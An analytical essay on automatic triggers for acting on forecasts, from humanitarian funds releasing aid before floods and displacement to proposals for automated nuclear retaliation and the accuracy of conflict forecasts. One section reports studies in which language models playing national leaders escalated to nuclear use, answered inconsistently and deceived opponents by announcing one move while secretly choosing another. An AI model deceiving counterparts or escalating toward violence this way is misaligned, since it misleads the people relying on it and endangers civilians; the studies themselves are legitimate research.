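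By mid-November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries that were active, under revision or in development, and about $68.7 million of that was still available. Since 2020, it had paid out $147 million under such frameworks, for about 6.1 million people. OCHA designs the frameworks for shocks that occur roughly once every three to five years, so most of them should release no money in most years.

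All 25 frameworks cover drought, floods, tropical cyclones or cholera. The closest to conflict is the cholera framework in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which can release money after an outside shock raises the risk of an outbreak. Displacement is one such shock, but the money then comes only after people have fled.

### A trigger that failed in Malawi

A preset rule works only if the measurement behind it is accurate. In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, for about $4.7 million. The policy paid according to a computer model that used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought would affect. The rains failed, and in 2016 about 6.5 million Malawians needed food aid. The model had estimated about 20,000, far too few for a payout.

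The error arose because the model was set up for a slow-maturing variety of maize. Many farmers had switched to a faster one, so the model compared the rainfall with the wrong growing season. After checking what farmers had planted, the agency reran the model with the right variety and agreed to pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the government declared a disaster.

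Lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped, because the estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 300. Malawi got its money because people outside the automatic process looked at the fields and had the authority to correct the model. They also had an independent count of hungry people that made the mistake obvious. Errors in a conflict model may be harder to detect. If reporters can't reach a district, a low count of attacks could mean that the district is peaceful or that nobody is recording the violence.

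Designers can also guard against misses before a scheme starts. In north-east Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee lowered the thresholds for a flood scheme so that families already affected by war had a better chance of getting cash. It also extended the warning time from seven days to two weeks, which made the forecasts less certain, and local monitors sent photos of the river by WhatsApp. The scheme forecast floods rather than conflict, but the Anticipation Hub (2025), a platform for anticipatory-action agencies, describes these changes as a response to conditions in a conflict zone.

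### Moving from floods to violence

Very few schemes act on a forecast of violence. The Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 262 active frameworks, up from 154 in 2024, and most are for floods, droughts and storms. The notes to the Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2025* say the total includes any framework active at some point in the year. The Hub's *From signals to systems* reports that only "a small fraction" concerned conflict and violence, and that even fewer dealt with displacement.

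ReliefWeb reports that almost 40% of activations in 2024 took place in fragile or conflict-affected countries. But that figure can include flood payments in countries at war, which are little evidence of whether an agency could have acted on a forecast of the fighting.

One reason for the gap is that forecasts of new conflict are still poor. Forecasts of what conflict does to people, such as driving them from their homes, tend to be better, so the Danish Refugee Council chose to predict displacement. Its programme, Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD), uses a model that looks three to four months ahead in individual districts and provinces. The model's basic equation is

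D(s,t) = D(s,t−1) + βx(t) + ε(t)

where D(s,t) is the number of displaced people in area s in month t. The term x(t) stands for conditions in that area and its neighbours, including violent events, food prices, the health of vegetation and how safe people feel. The weights β, which the model learns from past data, determine how much each condition matters, and ε(t) is the error. If an area had 20,000 displaced people last month and its conditions add 1,500, the new estimate is 21,500. The model uses the same weights everywhere and at all times, so it assumes that ten attacks have the same effect in a market town as in a remote village.

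The developers tested the model on the 45 provinces of Burkina Faso at seven past dates, using only data from before each date. They then imagined a rule that would trigger aid when the model predicted more than 1,200 additional displaced people.

| | More than 1,200 became displaced | 1,200 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alarm | 102 | 44 |
| Model gave no alarm | 53 | 116 |

The rule would have been right in 69% of the 315 cases. Kjærum and Madsen put misses at 17% and false alarms at 14% of all cases, but the model missed about a third of the cases in which displacement passed the threshold (53 of 155), and about 30% of its alarms were false (44 of 146). A fund could accept these error rates if each alarm led to a few cheap visits, but probably not if each one cost a million dollars.

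The model's average error was 15%, compared with 21% for a forecast that assumed no change. But where displacement rose by more than about 35%, the model's error was 34%. It is therefore least accurate in sudden surges, when early action matters most.

### Akobo in May 2024

In Akobo, a South Sudanese town on the border with Ethiopia, cattle raids, abductions and revenge killings between the Lou Nuer and Murle ethnic groups repeatedly force people to flee. The Danish Refugee Council and local peace committees worked out a plan that combined the forecast with signs residents recognise.

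In the first stage, a forecast of at least 1,000 more displaced people would prompt staff to assess needs and identify the households that would need help. If residents then felt unsafe on the edge of town or began moving into the centre, the peace committees on each side would start talks. If that failed, and raids and killings increased or young men disappeared from the markets to prepare for fighting, the organisation would step up the talks, warn the communities at risk and move relief supplies into place.

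In mid-May 2024 the model forecast that 1,500 people would be displaced over the next three months, according to the Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025). Violent incidents, restrictions on movement and the recruitment of children into armed groups had also risen sharply. The organisation paid for talks and other work to improve relations between the communities.

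The Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* credits this work with reducing the violence and helping people return. It reports savings of up to €6.6 for every euro spent and avoided costs of up to €600,000. ACLED's *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement* reports that the early response kept 2,800 people from being displaced. ACLED supplies conflict data for the model and presents the case as an example of what its data can do.

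ACLED's figure of 2,800 people is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 1,500. They might cover different periods or areas, or the forecast might have been too low. The difference matters because any saving depends on how many people would have fled without the talks, and the Anticipation Hub reports the saving without giving that number. If its two upper figures describe the same case, the project cost about €91,000. If the €600,000 also refers to ACLED's 2,800 people, each avoided displacement saved about €214. At that rate, the return would fall to about €3.5 per euro with 1,500 avoided displacements, and the project would have cost more than it saved with fewer than about 425.

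The Anticipation Hub writes that the talks contributed significantly to a fall in violence in Akobo, compared with neighbouring counties that had no early action. This comparison helps rule out region-wide causes, such as the start of the rains. But Akobo was not a random choice, and one county is a very small sample. An agency also acts when violence has been rising, and where raids come in cycles, violence may then fall without any intervention. Easton-Calabria (2024), in *Lessons learned*, evaluated the pilot using qualitative research, which can show whether residents thought the talks had calmed things down but is a weak basis for estimating how many people would otherwise have fled.

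Even for natural hazards, estimates of the return on early aid vary widely. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) reports that a dollar spent before a drought in southern Africa did as much good as $1.30 spent afterwards, while a model of floods in Nepal estimated a saving of about $35 per dollar over 20 years. The two figures measure different things, and a donor can't use either to estimate the return on peace talks. WFP has also run a stronger kind of test, a randomised trial described in *Nepal, Anticipatory Action*, which compared families who got cash before severe flooding with families who got the usual help afterwards. A similar trial would be difficult in Akobo, because an agency would have to withhold talks from some towns that expected an attack.

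Any protection the 2024 talks gave Akobo did not last. On 6 March 2026, South Sudan's army gave people 72 hours to leave the area ahead of planned operations. More than 200,000 people fled between 7 and 9 March, according to preliminary estimates in the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Escalating crisis in Akobo County, Jonglei State* (2026). Aid workers also withdrew. Talks between herding communities could not have stopped an army, and supplies stored in Akobo would have been little use to people who had to leave. The 2024 pilot addressed a local cycle of raids, and its results may not apply to a campaign by the state.

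The organisation is nonetheless extending AHEAD to seven countries, including Myanmar and Yemen, with Dutch government funding until the end of 2027. Its plans vary widely between places. In Burkina Faso in 2024, the model forecast that many people would arrive in the Dédougou area. *Demystifying anticipatory action for displacement* (Easton-Calabria, Huhn and Campo, 2025) describes how the organisation and local alert committees prepared residents for the newcomers, found housing sites and stored household goods. An agency can usefully provide this kind of help even if it has no influence over the fighting. In June 2026, the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a grant to take the approach to Nigeria and Colombia (*Danish Refugee Council*, 2026).

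### Joining the model to local knowledge

The Danish Refugee Council has since developed the Akobo plan into a two-part trigger for wider use. First, the model identifies districts where it forecasts an unusually large rise in displacement. Then people in those districts report signs that have tended to come before violence, such as closed roads, disrupted markets or more activity by armed groups. The more expensive actions require both the forecast and the local reports.

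Requiring both the model's forecast and local signals before releasing aid cuts false alarms but increases misses. In Burkina Faso, the model caught about 66% of the large increases and gave false alarms in about 28% of the other cases. If local signals caught 80% of the increases and gave false alarms in 20% of the other cases, and their errors were independent of the model's, requiring both would reduce false alarms to about 6% of the other cases but catch about 53% of the increases.

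This trade-off is easier to accept if staff take expensive or risky actions only when the evidence is stronger. After the forecast alone, they take steps that are cheap or useful even if the forecast is wrong, such as assessing needs. They wait for the second signal before they fill a warehouse or warn residents, because a false warning can lead a family to sell its animals and flee for nothing. Many of the extra misses therefore mean that aid arrives late from staff who have already prepared, which is much better than starting with no preparation.

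A weakness of the Akobo plan, though, is that the model's forecast comes first. If the forecast stays below the threshold while young men are leaving the markets to fight, the plan has no obvious way to start, even though the peace committees can see what is coming. Letting strong local signals start the process on their own would fix this, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate if they knew that aid would follow.

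Local signals may be at least as informative as the model. In the Sahel, researchers compared interviews about safety with the violence recorded a month later. They tested a rule that raised an alarm when 40% or fewer of the people interviewed felt able to move around freely. The rule was right 81% of the time about whether the next month would be very violent. The test covered violence, not displacement, and the data did not overlap enough for Kjærum and Madsen to test the model and the interviews together. The two-part trigger is a sensible design, but its overall accuracy is still unknown.

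Automatic release also creates a problem in conflicts that it doesn't in floods, because the people whose actions are forecast can react to it. If a payment reveals that an attack is likely, one side may attack first. Local officials may take the forecast as an accusation that they can't keep order, or suspect the agency of encouraging people to leave. Agencies could reassure the authorities by sharing forecasts with them, but not where the authorities are doing the fighting. Easton-Calabria and colleagues also worry that planning help for people on the move may make their displacement seem legitimate. An agency can reduce some of these risks in advance by choosing actions that reveal little about the forecast, but it is harder to write a rule that determines whether acting is safe in a particular week.

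### Letting a committee decide each time

Start Network, an international network of aid organisations, thinks fixed triggers are unsuitable for most conflicts. To request money from its Start Fund, a member organisation raises an alert with its evidence. A committee of members then decides each case separately, usually within 72 hours. If the violence doesn't happen, the recipient can return any unspent money.

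*Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations*, an article for Bond, a British network of charities, argues that floods follow regular patterns, so people can work out in advance which river level is dangerous. Conflicts lack such consistent indicators, and an agency that insists on a fixed trigger may wait for a signal that never comes. Committee members can weigh a market rumour against last year's election and ask whether they know enough to act. SPARC, a research programme covering 14 countries from Burkina Faso to Yemen, also doubts that the models of anticipatory action that work elsewhere are the best ones for conflicts.

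In 2026 the fund paid for aid in Mwenga, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. A local organisation, Humanitarian Action for Africa, combined field reports, displacement trends and projections, and estimated that 30,000 to 48,000 people would flee in the most likely scenario. It and a partner received £200,000, without a preset trigger, to help about 7,000 people with cash, medicines and hygiene kits, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Partners anticipate the impacts of conflict*. About half of the 1,000 households they supported had already fled, so the aid came late for them. Humanitarian Action for Africa both wrote the analysis and received some of the money, which is a good reason to have a committee question the evidence.

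Support for this approach comes mainly from Start Network's *Anticipating Conflict*, the first comprehensive review of the fund's own alerts about elections and conflict displacement. It shows that a committee can release money before a crisis peaks, but not whether a committee catches more crises or wastes less money than a rule would. Testing that would require a record of the alerts that each would have accepted or refused. Bond concedes that the fund's process has information gaps and may be biased. A committee may also repeat the problems that preset rules are meant to solve, for example by waiting for more certainty or favouring countries its members know well.

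UN officials have used the same kind of judgment. In 2022, forecasts of catastrophic floods in South Sudan were not reliable enough for a formal framework, but OCHA organised early action anyway, as Easton-Calabria (2023) recounts in *Acting in Advance of Flooding*. CERF provided $15 million, and the work kept the water out of a large camp for displaced people at Bentiu. The camp would have flooded under a strict rule that required a reliable forecast.

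Speed is a weaker argument for automatic release in conflicts than in storms. A committee that took 72 hours to decide would use up most of the warning time before a cyclone, but only about 3% of the 90 days or more that AHEAD's forecasts cover. By deciding in advance, a conflict fund mostly gains reserved money, an agreed plan and a threshold at which somebody must consider acting. It can have all of these and still leave the final decision to people. The Anticipation Hub describes "consensus-based triggers", in which experts or residents look at the evidence together and decide whether to start a plan they have already agreed on. The Honduran Red Cross uses consensus forecasts in its plan for large movements of people.

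Start Network is also developing pilots in Somalia and South Sudan that combine expert scenarios, predictive models and flexible triggers with money arranged in advance.

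## The case for automatic military response to a predicted attack

Supporters of automatic military response argue that leaders may have too little time to respond themselves. A president who learns that missiles are on their way may have less than ten minutes to decide, while a fund that pays for aid can take 72 hours and still act weeks before people flee. An attack could land, or kill the leaders, before anyone ordered a reply, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to attack. If a machine were certain to reply, the enemy would have much less to gain.

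### Choosing the response in advance

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known version of this argument in their 2019 article *America Needs a Dead Hand*. Both taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force personnel, and the Air Force's Air University carries the article on its site. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. In that time, satellites and radar have to confirm the attack, the president has to confer and choose a response while moving to safety, and the order has to reach the crews.

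Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would have to respond to a real attack without practice. They propose that each new president work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each, which software would store. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and show the president the stored response that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would select the response and authorise the strike itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy about the switch.

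An automatic military response resembles a preset rule for aid in that people make the hard choices while they have time to think. But Malawi's drought insurer could check its model against a count of hungry people, correct the error and pay late. Nobody can test a nuclear rule against past nuclear attacks or recall a launched missile. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged in 2019 that software cannot learn from repeated trials of nuclear war, because there are none.

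The main safeguard that advocates of automatic response propose is to have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data, and to bring in a person if the algorithms disagree. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes a harmless signal for a launch once in a thousand times. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion times. But if the same signals, such as glints of sunlight, cause errors in all three, the rate stays close to one in a thousand.

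The proposed system would respond to missiles in flight, not to a forecast of war. Lowther and McGiffin treat a strike on "strategic warning", meaning intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, as a separate option. They call such a pre-emptive attack, ordered by the president, antithetical to American values. Their argument about time cannot justify an automatic response to a conflict forecast, because a government that expects war next month has time to discuss what to do. A prediction only minutes ahead is a harder case. A system might, for example, infer from fuelling and radio traffic that a launch is close. Leaders would have little time, but the evidence would be much weaker than a radar track.

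### Whether a certain reply deters

The value of an automatic reply lies almost entirely in persuading the enemy not to fire, since it does not stop the missiles that set it off. There is some evidence that it could deter an attack. Payne, a strategist at King's College London, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more believable because it reduces human control.

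The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for a related purpose. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Lowther and McGiffin write that once Perimeter was active, it would respond to a loss of contact with the leadership by launching missiles that transmitted launch codes to the rest of the force. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, says the system instead passed launch authority to a lower-level official if the link to the leaders failed.

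In either version, Perimeter could have made Soviet leaders more patient. A leader who expects retaliation even if he is killed can wait to see whether the missiles are real instead of firing on an ambiguous warning. This is probably the best argument for automation, but it supports a system that waits for the attack to land. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would lose much of this advantage because it could reply while the missiles were still in the air. Their 2019 article also describes putting more American missiles on roads and railways, so that enough would survive a first strike to let leaders wait without automation. They object that the country would have to accept many deaths before it responded, but an automatic reply would not save those people either.

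The deterrent benefit also has to outweigh the risk of a mistake. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of firing in error, the chance over 30 years would be 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. It would then have to cut the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack over those 30 years by more than three percentage points, which is impossible if that chance was only 2% without the system. Nobody knows the real probability of either event. Using automatic mode only in crises would reduce the time in which the system could fire in error, but sensors are also likely to pick up the most unusual activity during a crisis.

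### How few people want it

Very few authors support giving a machine this authority. Lowther (2019) described the interest in the first article as "mostly critical" in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. O'Brien (2019) argued in the subtitle of one reply, *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

Even Lowther and McGiffin are cautious. In 2019 they wrote that their main concern was shrinking decision time, not whether the United States built this particular system. In 2024 they wrote that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already picked the responses. That is hard to accept because, in automatic mode, the software would decide whether an attack was real and which of the president's scenarios it matched, the two judgments most likely to be wrong.

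Ashley Deeks examines how a state might hand over the decision to use force without intending to. Her article *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024) treats automatic self-defence as a form of delegation, an idea she explains in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. Presidents already delegate military decisions to people and could also delegate them to machines. Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without asking first.

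Deeks gives the example of a cyber-defence system that responds to an attack on a military base by triggering implants already hidden in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage. A government could reach that point gradually, without its cabinet ever discussing whether a machine should be able to start a war. It might first let the system block intrusions, then let it disable the computers they come from, and later add the implants because the first two steps had worked well.

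Deeks does not recommend this. She worries that delegation weakens civilian command, that the delegate may not act as the president would have wanted, and that it obscures who made the decision. She wants Congress to require strong oversight by law.

### Two models that confirm each other

The main objection to automatic response is that a prediction can help cause the attack it predicts. In the United Nations University article *The Politics of Speed* (2026), Marwala imagines an AI that estimates a 70% likelihood of aggression by an adversary, and its side moves to a defensive posture. The adversary's AI classifies this as a sign of imminent attack, so the adversary prepares too, which seems to confirm the first estimate. Each side is then reacting to predicted intentions rather than to anything the other had decided to do.

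The fault is in how each model handles new evidence. A model that sees an alert should update its estimate like this:

odds of attack after the alert = odds before × (chance of an alert if an attack is planned ÷ chance of an alert if none is planned)

Suppose both countries' models have learned from past crises that an alert is three times as likely when an attack is planned as when it is not. Country A starts with Marwala's 70% risk of attack, or odds of 7 to 3, and puts its forces on alert. Country B had put the risk at 20%, or 1 to 4, but A's alert triples those odds to 3 to 4, about 43%. B then raises its own alert, which lifts A's estimate by the same factor to about 88%. If A takes a further step and B's model triples the odds again, B's estimate rises to 69%. Both estimates are now above 50%, though neither country has learned anything about the other's original plans.

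A's mistake was to count B's alert as new evidence. If B would have responded to A's move in the same way whether or not it planned to attack, the alert was not evidence of a plan, and A's estimate should have stayed at 70%. A model could in principle account for its own side's actions, but its designers would need to know how B's behavior when frightened differs from its behavior when planning a war, and there are few past cases to learn this from.

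Such a loop does not always end in war. The steps soon shrink to almost nothing if each side answers with one half as large as the one it saw, but they grow if each answers with a slightly larger one. People can also escalate this way without automation, as Europe's governments did when they mobilised against each other in 1914. Automation mainly removes the pauses in which somebody might choose a smaller step or call the other side.

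Marwala calls the fast version a "flash war" but gives no example of one. The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and most of the way back up within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled some of the worst trades, but a government cannot undo a missile strike. In Erskine's policy report, Deeks suggests that the United States and its closest intelligence allies test how their AI systems behave when set against one another. Such tests could catch a loop between allied systems, but an adversary is unlikely to provide its software for testing.

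### The Soviet model of an American attack

The closest historical case is a Soviet programme called RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It combined a worldwide search by spies for signs of an American first strike with a computer model of the balance of power. The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in the United States.

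The KGB, the Soviet security service, began running the model in 1979. It contained about 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, economic and political strength, and around 200 staff kept it up to date. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts considered 60 safe and 70 comfortable. At 40, the KGB and the military leadership would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. The model's results reportedly went every month to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body.

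The model measured relative strength rather than forecasting an attack, and its users assumed that the United States might strike if it got far enough ahead. The advisory board thought that even an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable, yet the United States did not attack. Better data would therefore not have corrected the warning, because the KGB misinterpreted what the number meant.

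Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, described a vicious circle in the spies' part of the programme. Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by their reports and demanded more. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German intelligence files that include a catalogue of 292 indicators, down to activity in the White House car park. In 1984 a senior KGB officer spoke of the problem of being deceived by faulty indicators, and the East German spy chief Markus Wolf asked for constant checks on whether a supposed crisis was real. The monthly reports nevertheless continued until April 1989, well after relations with the United States had improved.

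American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda, but the CIA (1997) judged that the fear was probably genuine. It may have peaked during the Able Archer exercise of November 1983, in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The NATO officers in charge saw evidence of unusual Soviet readiness and did nothing. The advisory board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean. A rule that raised NATO's readiness whenever Soviet readiness rose would have continued the escalation.

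RYaN is weaker evidence about machine authority. The advisory board found no sign that the computer model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how far it influenced the Politburo. People made every decision, pressured the spies and passed on the exaggerated reports, so the case does not show that software nearly started a war. It shows that leaders can take a dubious score seriously, especially if they trained as engineers, as most of the Politburo at the time had.

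### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet satellite warning system when, according to the US National Park Service, it showed five American missiles on their way. Petrov concluded that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that the system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

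Petrov judged the alert false mainly because he reasoned that the United States would open a war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar, which could have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He had no firm evidence when he decided. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, after the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters.

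Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch. The advisory board thought probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They would have had about ten minutes at most to decide, and nobody knows whether they would have launched on the basis of the satellite report alone. Petrov's judgment made it less likely that they would face that choice.

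Petrov's case shows that a person can bring in knowledge that the warning system lacks, such as how a real attack would probably begin, but not that people do this reliably. Another officer might have reported the alarm as genuine, and Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders. Designers could also write his reasons into a rule that ignores small launches and waits for radar. The United States already looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. But waiting for radar uses up the minutes that an automatic system is meant to save, and the temptation to act on the first sensor alone grows as flight times get shorter.

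### Language models in the leader's chair

Lowther and McGiffin want narrow algorithms with stored responses, and nobody in this debate proposes letting a large language model launch missiles. But armed forces and foreign ministries are starting to use these models for analysis, and researchers have tested in several experiments how the models behave when they advise or play national leaders.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state can do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times with the options shuffled,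 and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the crises, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know whether the model would give a different answer if asked again. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea involved a nuclear threat or strike, against 10% for the United States in the same situations. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so the results cannot show whether people would be more consistent.

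The models looked much more dangerous when they played against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides reflected on the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

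| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened or launched a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a feature of the game that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. In both cases the model had already chosen an extreme action, which the accident escalated to all-out war.

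GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a fixed last turn. The deadline made losing final without reducing the model's time to think. This is worrying for crisis software because a leader who expects to lose everything at a known moment is in much the same position. After nuclear moves of any kind, including threats, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. If real leaders behaved like this, announcing an automatic mode in a crisis would be more likely to provoke the enemy than to calm it. But 21 games are a small sample, the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, and the models were playing a game that one side had to win.

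Irrelevant details, such as the prompt's language, can also change a model's recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional nuclear state on whether to destroy a rival that could not retaliate. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a second test, with all prompts in English, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language.

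These rates are weak evidence of the advice a real government would get. Touchent presented the decision as a board game, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians, partly because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The more useful finding is that the sentence about language, which had no bearing on the strategic situation, more than halved the launch rate. A team that tested its system only in English could easily miss this effect.

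Earlier experiments with weaker models had similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as military and foreign-policy decision-makers. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Newer models are far better at reasoning about the other side's beliefs, and in Payne's games they used that skill to deceive their opponents as well as to understand them.

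### Promises and laws on human control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, includes no inspections and does not define control. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law instead calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though it does not specify that a machine would carry out the strike.

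American law also sets fairly weak limits on automation. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

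Lowther and McGiffin could argue that their automatic mode satisfies a promise of human control, because the president would have chosen every response in advance and switched the system on. The mode fits less easily with the American policy, which calls for human action when the decision is carried out. A promise that specified when a person must act would be much harder to evade.

All these commitments also cover only nuclear weapons, so they don't apply to the cyber-defence system that Deeks describes. Benjamin Zala explains in his brief in Erskine's policy report that conventional precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons can now threaten an enemy's nuclear forces or the systems that warn of an attack on them. If software automatically fired a conventional missile at a radar station, the other side might think a nuclear attack had begun. A state could therefore keep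 its promise about nuclear launches and still allow software to start a nuclear crisis. Zala wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early warning and in these non-nuclear weapons, including those of allies without nuclear arms.

Zala's proposal to restrict the uses of AI-assisted warnings addresses the problem more directly than a general promise of human control. If a state used the warnings only to move its forces out of danger, a false alarm would waste some fuel and disrupt a patrol. Zala also thinks pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its forces would survive a first strike, which would reduce the pressure to fire early. However, dispersing forces can look like preparing for war, so evasion could still feed the loop between two models. It would do so more slowly than a strike, and a government can reverse it by ordering its submarines back to port.

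The United States is already moving towards more AI in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that existing systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to help the Space Force discard false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Such a filter could have helped Petrov. It could also discard a real missile of an unfamiliar type, but operators would still have their other sensors, and the software would have no power to fire.

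## Whether conflict forecasts are accurate enough to carry authority

Conflict forecasts are fairly good at predicting where existing wars will continue and poor at predicting where new ones will start. A single accuracy figure tends to hide this difference, because most deaths in any year occur in places that were already violent. How accurate a forecast must be depends on the action it would trigger. A one-in-seven chance of war may be enough to justify stocking a warehouse with supplies, but it is far too low to justify an air strike.

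### Wars already under way

According to PRIO, VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Someone who copied the previous year's list might also have done well, since wars like those in Ukraine and Sudan go on for years. Forecasters call a simple rule like this a baseline, and a model is only worth using if it does better.

In an earlier VIEWS contest, teams predicted how the number of deaths would change, and most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. In the next contest, teams had to forecast a full range of possible death tolls. For its live test, they had to submit forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began.

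The winner for the 55 km map cells came from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, and *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes it. One set of decision trees estimates the chance that anyone will be killed in a cell in a given month, and another estimates how many will be killed if anyone is. The forecast for each cell is a list of 1,000 possible death tolls. If the chance of violence is 3%, 970 of them are zero and the other 30 come from the second set of trees.

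The judges mainly used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a spread of possible outcomes with what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives an 80% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of 50 deaths scores 0.2² × 50 = 2 if nobody dies and 0.8² × 50 = 32 if 50 people die. A forecast of zero deaths with no spread scores 0 and 50 in the same two cases. The mixed forecast does better on average only if 50 people die in more than one month in ten.

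In the test on 2018 data, the Munich model scored 0.130 on average, against 0.144 for a forecast that nobody would die anywhere (lower is better). In 2023 the scores were 0.215 and 0.224. Across six test years, the team's best version beat the best baseline by an average of only 0.007. The gap is small partly because about 99% of the cells have no deaths in a given month, and almost any forecast gets those right. Judged by the developers' simulations, the gain is worth roughly as much as correctly placing three or four more violent cells in every hundred, a real but modest improvement.

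The model was better at predicting where people would die than when. One typical mistake was to miss deaths in cells it expected to stay quiet. In one Cameroonian cell near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the model's 1,000 possible death tolls were zero, but a significant number of people died. Another was to flag quiet cells because they were close to active fighting. A peacekeeping mission could use these forecasts to choose which provinces to watch over the coming year, but they would be little help in choosing the week for a patrol.

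*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports much larger gains for a newer model, tested on August 2024 to July 2025. It measures error as root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. For country forecasts one month ahead, the error was 105 deaths for DynAttn and 282 for VIEWS. At twelve months, it was 278 for DynAttn and 505 for VIEWS. However, DynAttn's developers ran the comparison themselves, on a single year in which a few huge wars dominate the error.

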